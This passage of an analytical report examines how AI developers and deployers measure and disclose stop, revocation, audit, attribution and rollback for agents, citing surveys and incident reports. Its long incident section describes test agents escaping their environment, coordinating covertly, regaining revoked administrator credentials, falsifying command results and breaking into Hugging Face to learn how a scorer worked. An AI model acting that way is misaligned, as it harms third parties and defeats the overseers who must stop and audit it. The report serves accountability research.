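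Attribution also depends on the customer. A company that uses OpenAI's API can attach an optional identifier for each of its users, so that OpenAI can restrict one user instead of the whole company. Anthropic's Claude Code supports OpenTelemetry, an open standard for exporting activity data to other systems, but the customer has to collect the data and decide how long to keep it.

### Why these figures and not others

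The closest published information on each function either answers a different question or has no number:

| Function | Closest information | Form | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop control | Users interrupt 5% to 9% of Claude Code turns | Number | How long the agent keeps acting |
| Revocation | Dots respond correctly to changed instructions or permissions in 45 of 49 trials | Number | How long a credential stays valid |
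| Audit trail | OpenAI monitors all internal tool use by Astra | Description | What share of actions leaves a usable record |
| Attribution | OpenAI's customers can attach an identifier for each end user | Description | What share of actions someone can trace to a person |
| Rollback | 0.8% of API tool calls appear irreversible | Number | What share of mistakes someone reversed |

Selective disclosure explains part of this pattern. The comparisons in OpenAI's system card mostly favour the new model, which is what Milgrom's salesman would choose to show. But OpenAI's short summary states that Astra's behaviour is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and the full card reports that Astra was flagged more often for searching for credentials. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 cites recent incidents in raising the company's estimate of the risk that misalignment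 will cause catastrophic harm, from "very low" to "low". Companies that only wanted to look good would have left these findings out or made them harder to find.

Security is a better reason for withholding some information. OpenAI withholds parts of its internal safeguards report because they could help attackers, and a precise account of what its monitor misses might help them too. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) omits the names of affected organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. In one type of case, Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it should not have, including websites run by US government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency involved but did not name them publicly.

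Neither reason explains the missing response times well. A monitor that alerts staff almost certainly records when it did so, and whoever stops the agent could record that time too. An attacker would learn much less from the median delay than from the monitor's blind spots. More likely, developers measure what they need for their own decisions. They have to test a model's behaviour before releasing it, but nobody has to approve a revocation time. Anthropic acknowledges that its usage figures exist because it chose to build the infrastructure to collect them, and a developer could do the same for response and recovery times.

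For customers' agents, divided responsibility is the strongest explanation. Anthropic can count nearly a million tool calls without knowing which belong to the same run, whether a trade went through or whether someone later corrected it. Only the customer could combine these facts into a figure for its own agent.

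## Surveys and interviews inside organisations that deploy agents

Deployers publish little about their agents, so most evidence about how they run agents comes from surveys and interviews, which usually omit the employer's name.

Few of the percentages that surveys report are accountability metrics. Many of them are only the share of respondents who say that their organisation has a control.

### What "mature" governance means

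According to Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), 21% of companies have a mature model for governing autonomous agents. Deloitte, which sells consulting services, surveyed 3,235 senior leaders in 24 countries in August and September 2025. Half worked in IT and half elsewhere in the business, and all their organisations already used AI daily.

Deloitte prints the survey question under most of its charts but not beside the 21% figure, and it doesn't define "mature". Respondents may have applied the word to different things, such as a complete audit trail or a committee that meets once a month. Deloitte recommends audit trails that capture the full chain of an agent's actions, but its findings on agents don't include how many companies keep one, or any figures on named owners, cut-off times or recovery.

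Only 23% of the companies used agents at least moderately at the time, and the rest used them minimally or not at all. Many respondents were therefore rating governance that had hardly been tested in practice. Deloitte also interviewed 15 executives and AI leaders. One had discovered that their organisation had no clear inventory of the AI tools and models it was running, because teams had built them without central tracking. A leader unaware of this could sincerely have rated the same organisation's governance as mature.

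A 2026 opinion article in Observer cites the 21% figure without mentioning that Deloitte collected the answers in the summer of 2025. The article describes it as the share of leaders "reporting mature governance" and places it next to a forecast for the end of 2026.

McKinsey, another consultancy, more recently surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June 2026 (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). Its report, *The state of AI in 2026*, defines agents as systems based on foundation models that act in the real world and can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own. Among organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40% of respondents said they were scaling up agents, compared with 27% a year before.

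Tinkoff and colleagues publish no figures on inventories, logs, owners, cut-off or recovery. The closest survey item is whether a company is working to mitigate "unauthorized or unintended action". The 92 respondents whose companies gained most from AI were much more likely to say yes. But "working to mitigate" could describe either a training course or a system that revokes credentials automatically.

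### Agents that the security team did not know about

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a not-for-profit that promotes good security practice, asked more specific questions for *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026). It surveyed 418 IT and security professionals online in January 2026. Token Security, which sells software for finding and managing the identities of agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire. CSA's analysts interpreted the answers.

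| Topic | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Inventory | 82% discovered previously unknown agents in the past year; 68% were highly confident of their visibility |
| Purpose and permissions | 59% clearly document an agent's purpose; 68% review permissions |
| Monitoring | 59% monitor mostly at intervals |
| An agent exceeds its scope | 38% require human approval; 24% require a log entry; 11% block the action automatically |
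| Retirement | 21% have a formal process; 19% are highly confident that they fully retire agents |
| Recovery | No published figure |

The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced the first result under a headline that 82% of enterprises "have" unknown agents. Respondents had reported discovering such agents, which does not show that they still have unknown ones. The result also depends partly on how well companies search for agents, and a company that never looked would count towards the 18% even if it had unknown agents.

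If everyone answered both questions, at least half of the respondents had found unknown agents and were also highly confident of their visibility. These answers don't necessarily conflict, since a security team may be confident because it has just completed a search. Whether they do depends on whether respondents took "visibility" to mean having a list of agents or having a record of what each one did, which is much harder to produce.

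The wording changed again when others cited it. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) warns that a vendor's survey should "be read as rough", but describes the 82% as organisations that found agents nobody had approved. Someone may well have approved them, since a sales manager can set up an agent without telling the security team, and respondents most often found unknown agents in internal automation. In that case responsibility is divided rather than control being completely absent, because the agent has an owner and perhaps a log, but the security team doesn't know about either.

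If respondents could choose only one answer, the share of companies that log such actions could be much higher than the 24% reported for logging, because a company that requires both approval and a log entry would appear in only one group.

The figures on retiring agents are the closest to a measure of revocation. CSA reports that many agents remain after they are no longer needed and keep their credentials. About two-thirds of respondents review what agents may do, but only about one-fifth have a formal process for ending agents' access. Neither figure measures how many old credentials still work.

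The Cloud Security Alliance had already run a similar survey for Zenity, which sells security software for agents, with 445 responses from September and November 2025. Its *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) gives the most direct figures on ownership. Only 15% of respondents said that more than three-quarters of their agents had a defined owner, and 34% said that between 26% and 50% did.

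It also reports that detecting and responding to incidents took hours or even days. This is the closest any survey here comes to measuring how long it takes to cut off an agent's access, but the figure includes the time before anyone noticed a problem. It therefore doesn't show whether companies were slow to notice problems or slow to revoke access, for example because they had to find the credentials first.

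### Sponsors, samples and the word "incident"

A sponsor can influence a survey's findings by choosing what to ask about. Token Security sells tools for discovering agents and managing them until they are retired, and its survey produced figures on unknown agents and agent retirement. Zenity sells tools for monitoring agents while they run, and its survey produced figures on agents that exceed their permissions. Neither announcement includes a figure for how many mistaken actions organisations reversed.

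Sponsors also choose what to emphasise. Token Security (2026) wrote that the results "confirmed what we've suspected". Zenity's chief executive said scope violations were routine for nine in ten organisations, although only 53% of respondents reported that an agent had exceeded its permissions. He seems to have counted everyone, including people who didn't know, except the 8% who said this never happens.

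The samples may bias the results in the same direction. If CSA had drawn its 418 respondents at random, the 82% would be accurate to within about four percentage points. But CSA says only that it ran an online survey, and security managers who have just dealt with a runaway agent are probably more willing to answer a questionnaire about agents.

Survey results also depend on what respondents count as an agent. In another survey, with Strata, the Cloud Security Alliance noted that the number of agents respondents reported reflected confusion about what counts as an autonomous one. A company that counts every scheduled script will find more unknown agents than one that counts only systems built on a language model.

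These problems are clearest in the figures on incidents. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), a separate survey of about 500 organisations, gives a far lower rate than either of CSA's:

| Survey | Respondents | What they reported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Token Security | 418 IT and security professionals | At least one agent-related incident in the past year | 65% |
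| Cloud Security Alliance, for Zenity | 445 IT and security professionals | A security incident involving an agent in the past year | 47% |
| McKinsey | About 500 people responsible for or expert in AI governance, risk or investment | AI-related incidents | About 8% |

The three figures average 40%, but that average does not describe any real group of companies. A security engineer may count it as an incident when an agent opens the wrong folder, while a governance director may hear only about cases that reached the board. If so, part of the gap between the figures would be a sign of divided responsibility, because people in the same company would know about different incidents. The surveys can't confirm this because they covered different companies.

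McKinsey also has commercial interests, since it sells advice and presents spending on responsible AI as a way to get more value from the technology. An incident rate of 8% suits that message better than 65% would.

### An academic study of agents in use

An academic study, *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), gives a more cautious picture. The researchers interviewed 20 teams that build agents and received 306 survey responses between April and November 2025. They based their main results on the 86 responses about agents in production or in a pilot.

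Most of these agents had limited autonomy. Of the 60 respondents who answered the question, 68% said their agent took at most about ten steps before a human intervened, and 47% said fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams used workflows whose sequence the builders had largely fixed in advance. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so in a sandbox.

Teams also limited what a mistake could damage. One agent examines faults in live systems and writes reports for engineers, but can't change the systems. Other teams let agents write only in a sandbox, where automatic checks run before any change reaches the live system. A company that deploys such an agent has a good reason not to publish a recovery rate, because the agent has made no outside changes to reverse.

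Governance was the top development priority for only 3% of respondents, compared with 38% for core technical performance, which includes reliability. Respondents had to rank their priorities, so the other 97% did not necessarily neglect governance. But engineers with limited time tend to measure what they rank first. Even for performance, 15 of the 20 interviewed teams had no set of test tasks with expected results. Teams commonly measured how much time the agent saved, which is easier to calculate than how much risk it added.

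Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is biased. They found participants partly through their own professional networks, some companies' policies ruled out interviews, and the study focused on teams whose agents had succeeded. Their findings and CSA's could both be accurate, because these teams described agents they had built deliberately, while CSA's respondents described all the agents they had found on their company's systems, including ones that colleagues had set up without telling them.

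The study also ended before Claude Code stopped asking most individual and team users to approve each action, so the limits that Pan and colleagues found may have loosened since.

### When records change the work

Keeping better records has drawbacks beyond the cost of storage and software, because the people who appear in the records may react to them. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. It first screened 400 professionals with software development experience through Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. The final 100 came from 21 countries, and most had no more than five years' experience. They answered multiple-choice questions and could add comments. The survey covered algorithmic systems in general, so its percentages don't apply directly to agents.

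The title adapts an idea that Philip Agre published in 1993. Before a computer can track an activity, people have to reorganise it into steps the computer can record, and they then adjust their behaviour to the record. Chappidi and colleagues illustrate this with employers that measure office attendance by badge swipes. Some employees swipe in and leave soon after. Amazon responded by counting only visits of at least two hours.

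Among the respondents' organisations, 87% kept records automatically and 47% also kept some by hand. Fifteen per cent of respondents thought their organisation was failing to record something it should or would prefer to record, while 16 per cent said it had to record things it would rather not.

Organisations kept these records mainly for their own use. The most common purpose was to monitor or improve the system's performance (74%), followed by checking that it worked correctly (65%). Legal compliance was a reason for 31%. Only 11% had received outside questions or challenges about their records, so most may never have faced the kind of questioning that Bovens considers part of accountability.

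Forty-seven percent of respondents said their organisations used the records to monitor or improve staff performance. One wrote of an "Orwellian feeling", and others described colleagues who had become less active or depressed. However, of the 58 respondents who said record-keeping had changed their organisation, 50 considered the changes positive, and some said staff had become more careful.

Twenty-three respondents said that employees had tried to push back against record-keeping or evade it. In one workplace, people changed large amounts of data to meet their performance targets and changed it back after the audit, so an auditor who saw only the data from the day of the audit would have found nothing wrong.

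The conflict between accountability and surveillance is hard to avoid with agents because attribution depends on naming people. An auditor can use a log to see who approved an agent's emails, but a manager can use the same log to count how many emails each employee approves per hour. If the manager then sets an hourly target, employees may approve emails without reading them, and even a complete log would not be evidence that anyone had reviewed them.

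Shi and DiFranzo therefore argue that more logging is not always better. They recommend that companies keep evidence for a defined purpose and a justified period, and restrict access by role, but let anyone who needs to question an action see the relevant evidence.

### Who owns an agent and who may stop it

In 82% of the organisations that Chappidi and colleagues studied, at least one person or group inside the organisation had to ensure that staff followed the record-keeping rules, typically senior managers or the legal, audit, security or IT department. This counts against the simplest version of the divided-responsibility explanation, that nobody is responsible for records. But Chappidi and colleagues don't report who combined the records into figures or decided what outsiders could see.

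Responsibility for agents seems less settled. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) describes practitioners who fear that agents will keep assigning themselves tasks "without a clear human owner" to shut them down. They worry most about agents with write access, because the damage these agents do may be irreversible. One practitioner insisted that a human must approve any change to machine settings. CSA's survey for Zenity suggests that these fears are reasonable, though the fears themselves don't show how often companies lose track of an agent's owner.

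A named owner may also leave. *Who Can Say No?* points out that an agent stores its instruction but not the purpose behind it, and keeps running after the person who set it up has left. The paper proposes a register of agents, which could help a successor decide whether to keep an agent running.

McKinsey found that organisations with clear ownership of responsible AI averaged 2.6 on its four-level maturity scale, compared with 1.8 for those with no clearly accountable function. Divided responsibility could explain the gap, but ownership may not have caused it. A company that takes AI risks seriously is more likely both to appoint an owner and to build good controls. These owners were also responsible for AI in general, and may have had no authority over a particular agent's credentials.

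Interviews could show how these responsibilities work in practice, but research on agents has often concentrated on the people who work most closely with them. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) uses interviews to examine how developers supervise software agents. A developer can explain how she checks an agent's code but may have no say in whether her employer reports the agent's mistakes. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) left for future research the question of how teams negotiate responsibility after a failure. It found that the terms of service for AI coding assistants make users responsible for checking the output, and warned that this work could fall to people who lack the time or budget for it.

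When responsibility is divided between companies, each may have an incentive not to record what their agents pass to one another, because the record would help to assign blame. The article in Observer uses the hypothetical example of a patient who receives the wrong medicine after several companies' agents have handled the prescription. Each company has a log of what its own agent did, but nobody has recorded what one agent passed to the next. This account of the incentives is an opinion rather than a finding.

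### Withheld figures and figures nobody had

The surveys suggest that many deployers lack reliable company-wide figures, so they have none to withhold. Suppose a company knows of 40 agents and can name an owner for 36 of them. It could report that 90% have an owner. If a search then found 20 more agents with no owner, the share would fall to 60%. Nobody at the company could have calculated the lower figure before the search, so the company was not hiding it.

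The search also made the company look worse, so managers who can choose whether to obtain information, as in Gietzmann and Ostaszewski's model, have a reason not to look. The figure may have been missing at first because responsibility was divided, with each department setting up its own agents, but the incentive not to search could keep it missing for years.

Withholding is a more plausible explanation when the missing information concerns a single known agent. Automatic records are widespread among the organisations that Chappidi and colleagues surveyed, and one respondent feared that leaked data could help competitors. Pan and colleagues, who obtained information about deployed agents only under confidentiality agreements, note that companies typically keep it private. However, the companies' teams mostly shared information about design and performance, which doesn't show that they also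 had revocation times or recovery rates.

None of these surveys reports how many companies have measured such a figure and kept it private. Researchers could ask companies when they last timed how long it takes to revoke an agent's access, and whether anyone outside the company has seen the result. Answers to the first question would give an estimate of q, which in Dye's model is the share of companies with no figure, and answers to the second would show how many of the others disclose theirs. Anonymous respondents would have less reason to hide a bad result than companies that publish under their own names, although some would probably guess their answers.

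## The reports on OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

A public incident is better than anonymous surveys for testing why companies report so little, because outsiders can compare the company's account with other accounts. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents had attacked it. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July and published a technical report on 26 August. The same day, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, released *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The investigation relied mainly on the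 agents' transcripts and messages.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills, with some of OpenAI's usual safeguards switched off. OpenAI meant them to work separately, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages through an internal software store, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they searched for ways to cheat.

### From the first warning to disclosure

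OpenAI's technical report gives enough dates to reconstruct who knew what and when:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace it to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advise that nobody needs to stop the run |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have gained administrator access to the software store; they take it offline and revoke the agents' credentials |
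| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's systems and remain until Hugging Face cuts them off |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | OpenAI receives a new alert and starts stopping the evaluation |
| 20 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face to replace some credentials, and the companies make the connection |
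| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its agents were involved |

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the intrusion to attribute it to its own agents. The public disclosure came 24 days after the alert on 27 June and one day after OpenAI made the attribution.

The 24 days are counted from 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, so OpenAI did not overlook an attack for that whole period. The agents that carried out the attack came from runs that began on or after 7 July. Stopping the June run would not by itself have prevented the attack, although a fuller investigation might have delayed the restart. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The delay is about 56 days if counted from when a team noticed the behaviour in May.

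By 5 July, OpenAI also knew that agents had taken over part of its own infrastructure. The next day, it reported the weakness to JFrog, which makes the store's software. The technical report mentions no public statement about the compromise at the time.

### Tracing the attack to OpenAI

Hugging Face knew by 16 July what the agents had done in its systems, but not which model they ran on. OpenAI could recognise its own agents but didn't know that they had attacked anyone. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer on 17 July, neither company knew that OpenAI was the source of the attack.

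Three days later, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had saved in an outside account. They asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Hugging Face had also found the same outside account and the network name of OpenAI's software store. OpenAI does not report when Hugging Face first saw that name. If Hugging Face saw it before 17 July, the companies could have made the connection three days sooner by sharing what they had found.

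Inside OpenAI, tracing an action to one agent was difficult because many research workloads shared a credential for the software store. OpenAI describes this sharing as deliberate, even though it lists "insufficient attribution" among the risks that its network controls should have addressed.

Wijk and colleagues therefore worked backwards from the messages. They took a random sample of 100 and had an AI model search the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. The model found the exact action behind 93 messages and the likely agent behind another six. Attribution rates are rarely measured in real incidents. This one covers messages rather than actions inside Hugging Face, and OpenAI made the search possible weeks after the event.

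Both reports also trace responsibility only as far as the agents, and neither identifies who approved the runs or who had the authority to stop them. There are good reasons not to name junior staff in public, but a report could give their roles. OpenAI now plans to define which teams must respond to such incidents and who decides whether to pause activity, isolate systems or notify affected parties. This suggests that these responsibilities were unclear in June.

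### Two records of the same attack

Hugging Face's log of the attack is large. The company's later technical account, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions in roughly 6,280 groups. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the daily totals add up to 17,613.

The total includes only the actions that Hugging Face recovered, so it is a minimum. The company rebuilt them from the agents' logs on an outside sandbox that the agents had used. It could not calculate what share of the agents' actions it had recovered without a second count, which OpenAI's report does not provide.

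The incident's duration depends on which actions are counted. The recovered log covers almost four and a half days, from 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July (UTC). The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* gives two and a half days for the same actions, which is closer to the time the agents spent inside Hugging Face's own systems.

Hugging Face used AI to analyse the log in hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of attack commands. It switched to an open model on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. METR's team had the same kind of problem at OpenAI until OpenAI removed the filter for them. Filters meant to stop hackers can therefore slow down a victim's investigation, and a smaller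 company without its own hardware might have had no alternative.

The two sets of records led to different conclusions about motive. Hugging Face inferred from the agents' actions that they wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI gives a similar explanation. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the main aim was to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many agents had already worked out the answers but assumed in their reasoning that the scorer would reject an answer obtained by cheating. The scorer made no such check. An action log shows what an agent took but not why, and whoever has to stop it from happening again needs to know the reason.

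### Access that came back

OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials on 5 July and removed the shared credential from new research workloads by the next day. Agents soon regained access. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and shortly after midnight UTC an agent reached the internet again. On 9 July the rebuilt store issued access tokens valid for a year. Ten days later, agents in a separate run found material that earlier agents had left and used it to regain administrator access.

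The agents could create new administrator credentials when old ones stopped working, which is a harder problem than the derived credentials that Zhu and Wang describe. A report that every known credential had been revoked on 5 July could have been accurate but still given a false impression of safety.

The evidence that Hugging Face's revocation worked is better. Wijk and colleagues found transcripts from 13 July in which agents recorded that their credentials no longer worked, and one agent posted this on the message board. About 58 hours passed between the first confirmed leak of data from Hugging Face's systems and the last action in its recovered log.

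By then most of the attackers had already stopped. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including leading coordinators of the attack, ended at the same moment. This was the largest single halt of the incident, and nobody has publicly explained it, including OpenAI in its report. Wijk and colleagues think that some outside process killed the agents, but they did not confirm it, and the halt may have been unrelated to the incident.

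OpenAI's list of events allows a more exact calculation for 19 July:

| Interval | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the alert to the first attempt to stop the runs | 12:03 | 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| From an agent creating an administrator account to its deletion | 16:48 | 00:55 the next day | 8 hours 7 minutes |

Agents read 956 stored secrets in the first interval. These intervals are response times, which developers' system cards leave out. They appear here because a serious incident led OpenAI to publish times to the minute, though the company did not calculate the intervals.

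The shutdown continued for more than a week. Early on 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with the main model's family was shut down, but on 29 July OpenAI found another version still running and shut that down too. OpenAI needed a complete list of copies to know that it had stopped them all.

OpenAI has since set a target of notifying staff within 30 minutes after its monitors detect worrying behaviour. If the teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they should pause the activity. OpenAI has not yet published results that would let customers or regulators check whether it meets these targets.

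### What the companies restored

Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. It found no evidence that anyone had tampered with public models or datasets, and verified that its published software was clean. The claim about the software is stronger, because "no evidence" depends on how thoroughly someone looked. Agents proposed one change to a private code repository, but it never became part of the product.

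OpenAI rebuilt the affected parts of its research systems. It reports no effect on its customers' data and no sign that other workloads ran software the agents had altered.

None of this could undo the agents' copying. They had downloaded four private code repositories and posted some private data to public pages. OpenAI says it removed files from the outside account that the agents had used, but it doesn't report how many copies of Hugging Face's data existed or what share it deleted, both of which are needed to calculate a recovery rate.

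### How far METR could trust the transcripts

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. On the first visit, OpenAI gave them about 80 selected transcripts, then about 200 more. On the second, they traced a sample of messages and found that these transcripts covered only a minority of the activity related to the attack. OpenAI repeated the check and put the share at roughly 30%.

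For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simple search that the investigators could assess. With the earlier set, this made about 1,300. The investigators estimate that the agents in this collection wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages, and that the collection contains a little over 90% of the activity on the message board. If they had stopped after the first visit, as planned, they would have based their report on less than a third of the evidence.

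The investigators learned only on their third visit that agents had falsified parts of the record. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, showed a fake result for at least one command. Signed log entries would not have prevented this falsification. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but an earlier search for deception had missed them, and the investigators cannot rule out subtler ones.

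The two reports published on 26 August are hard to reconcile on whether logs were affected. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs used by its automated graders and monitors. Wijk and colleagues found falsified results in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both could be right if the monitors use a different log from those transcripts, but neither OpenAI nor Wijk and colleagues explain whether they do. Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report before they published theirs.

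The record had other weaknesses:

- **Times:** The transcripts did not show when each action happened. OpenAI considered it infeasible to recover all the times, so the investigators estimated them and checked the method against 20 exact ones.
- **Earlier events:** They saw only one transcript from before 6 July and relied on OpenAI's assurance that they had missed no critical steps.
- **Integrity of the messages:** OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained access that might have let them edit it. The investigators found no successful edits but could not exclude them.
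- **AI analysis:** The transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model, and the investigators could not be sure that its analysis was honest.

### The dispute over the terms

OpenAI was under pressure to release details before METR's team arrived. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported on 24 July that the company had promised a technical report but given no date. The next day Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, posted that he had asked OpenAI to release the details for others in the industry to study. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported that he called for "radical transparency".

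METR had meanwhile proposed, according to The Decoder, that AI companies keep systematic records of incidents in which agents act against their users' intentions, and investigate the root causes of the worst ones. It wanted independent researchers to lead these investigations or at least review them in depth. METR did not regard this incident as isolated, because it had already documented 44 at several developers. It accepted that a full investigation might take weeks or months and that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

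What METR's team received at OpenAI was the narrower kind:

| What METR's proposal calls for | What the team had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, which OpenAI had locked away |
| Complete transcripts | Most of the activity from 7 to 13 July |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
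| Searches of the training data | Out of scope |
| Whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern | Out of scope |
| Whether the developer's remedies address the causes | Out of scope |

OpenAI set the period covered as 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions in METR's proposal, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. None was about how OpenAI had responded to the warnings.

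OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, except a general description of the terms. It allowed only 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version contained more than 100. The investigators kept one protection, a statement at the top of the report on whether OpenAI had removed anything important to their conclusions without letting them disclose it. They stated that it had not, apart from the redactions marked in the text. Readers cannot check this, but the investigators risked their own reputation by saying it.

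A reader who commented on the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, was glad that OpenAI had allowed the investigation but thought the team "way too small" and the scope far too narrow. The reader asked why nobody independent had examined the agents' takeover of OpenAI's systems or how the behaviour arose. The reader also gave the permitted dates as 7 to 13 July, but the formal period began on 26 June. The error makes little practical difference because nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later.

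Wijk and colleagues accepted no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI for the analysis. They praise the company for inviting them back twice and regard the exercise as a precedent for others. They stand by their conclusions, but disclose in a footnote that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced judgement calls during drafting and redaction.

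OpenAI presents its report as a way to share lessons with the industry. It says outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validated key findings, but does not specify which findings. It also says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

### Design, structure or incentives

System design accounts for several gaps. The shared credential made it harder to tell agents apart, the transcripts lacked times, and some activity was lost when the agents' environments reset. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads within about a day once it had a reason to, so using it had been a choice rather than a technical necessity. The focus of OpenAI's monitoring was also a choice, and it had concentrated on internal coding agents rather than research runs. OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before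 the breach, but that estimate benefits from hindsight, and nobody outside the company has published a check of it.

Divided responsibility best explains the delay before disclosure. On 27 June, responders identified both the message board and the test behind it. When OpenAI rebuilt the software store on 5 and 6 July, the existence of the board and the significance of the agents' messages were still "not apparent to leaders" in charge of detection and response. The information was inside the company for at least nine days without reaching the people who needed it. Information was also divided between companies, and OpenAI and Hugging Face could identify the source only by combining what each had found. Once they did, OpenAI disclosed within a day, which is hard to reconcile with an attempt to keep its role secret.

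Incentives had more influence on what came afterwards. OpenAI decided which period the investigators could examine and what they could publish, and the investigators had a reason to want to be invited back. OpenAI didn't necessarily use this control to hide a particular fact. It gave them far more data than it had first offered, and both reports contain findings that embarrass it. But the terms excluded the company's response to the warnings, so the main evidence that responsibility was divided inside OpenAI is the company's own account. "Not apparent" is also a more comfortable explanation for the company's leaders than having known about the warnings and restarted the tests anyway, and METR's team had no mandate to find out which was true.

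## How late and how complete other incident disclosures were

OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack ten days after the intrusion began. Most disclosures take longer. Manifold Security, which sells security for AI agents, keeps a register of publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions their operators did not intend. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, the register held 59 incidents by 30 October 2026, all from July 2025 to September 2026. The median time from an agent's first action to the company's disclosure was 70 days.

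That figure is measured from when the agent acts, so it includes both the time a company takes to notice an incident and the time it then takes to disclose it. A company that notices an intrusion after 69 days and announces it a day later has the same figure as one that notices immediately and waits 70 days to announce it.

The 70-day median is also probably too low for incidents in general. Manifold can't count incidents that nobody has made public, and an action from September 2026 could be in the register by 30 October only if someone disclosed it within two months. If there were 20 more incidents that companies had kept secret, the true median would be the 40th-shortest delay instead of the 30th.

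### What the disclosures leave out

Companies fully disclosed the root cause in about 14 of the 59 incidents (24%) and gave the exact model and version in only about seven (12%). Manifold also examined what it calls "core details" of the agent's setup, including the model and version, the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives) and the reasoning settings. It found that companies had not entirely revealed 92% of these details. Naming the model but not the version would presumably count as incomplete.

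Manifold has a commercial reason to emphasise how little customers know about agents, but its figure for model and version depends little on judgement. The figure is low, given that companies could easily publish this information and that Ezell and colleagues would include it in any incident report. A developer reporting on its own agent knows which version it ran, so system design can't explain the omission. A deployer that rents an agent from another company may not know, and divided responsibility is then a better explanation. The published percentages don't separate developers from deployers.

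### Why the registers differ

Two other counts are lower than Manifold's, although one of them covers a much longer period:

| Register | Incidents | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold Security | 59 | Publicly reported harmful actions that the operator did not intend, July 2025 to September 2026 |
| METR | 44 | Cases in which an agent clearly acted against the user's intention, including some from METR's own tests |
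| Vienna Agentic Incidents Database | 30 | Incidents with autonomous agents since 2022, including deletions, intrusions, financial transactions and interference with shutdown controls |

The description of the Vienna database comes from an ITWeb news article. The three registers may overlap, so adding their totals could count some entries more than once.

*Documented AI Agent Incidents* describes 44 incidents, a collection METR began for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Eighteen of the incidents come from METR's own tests of models, in which it found more than 100 cases of cheating and kept the ones it considered most interesting. Another 24 come from public documents, and companies in the pilot shared the last two anonymously.

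Of the 24 public incidents, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Google and Meta have none. Anthropic's total is the highest mainly because it disclosed more. A company that expects readers to compare these totals has a reason to publish less. METR warns that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch.

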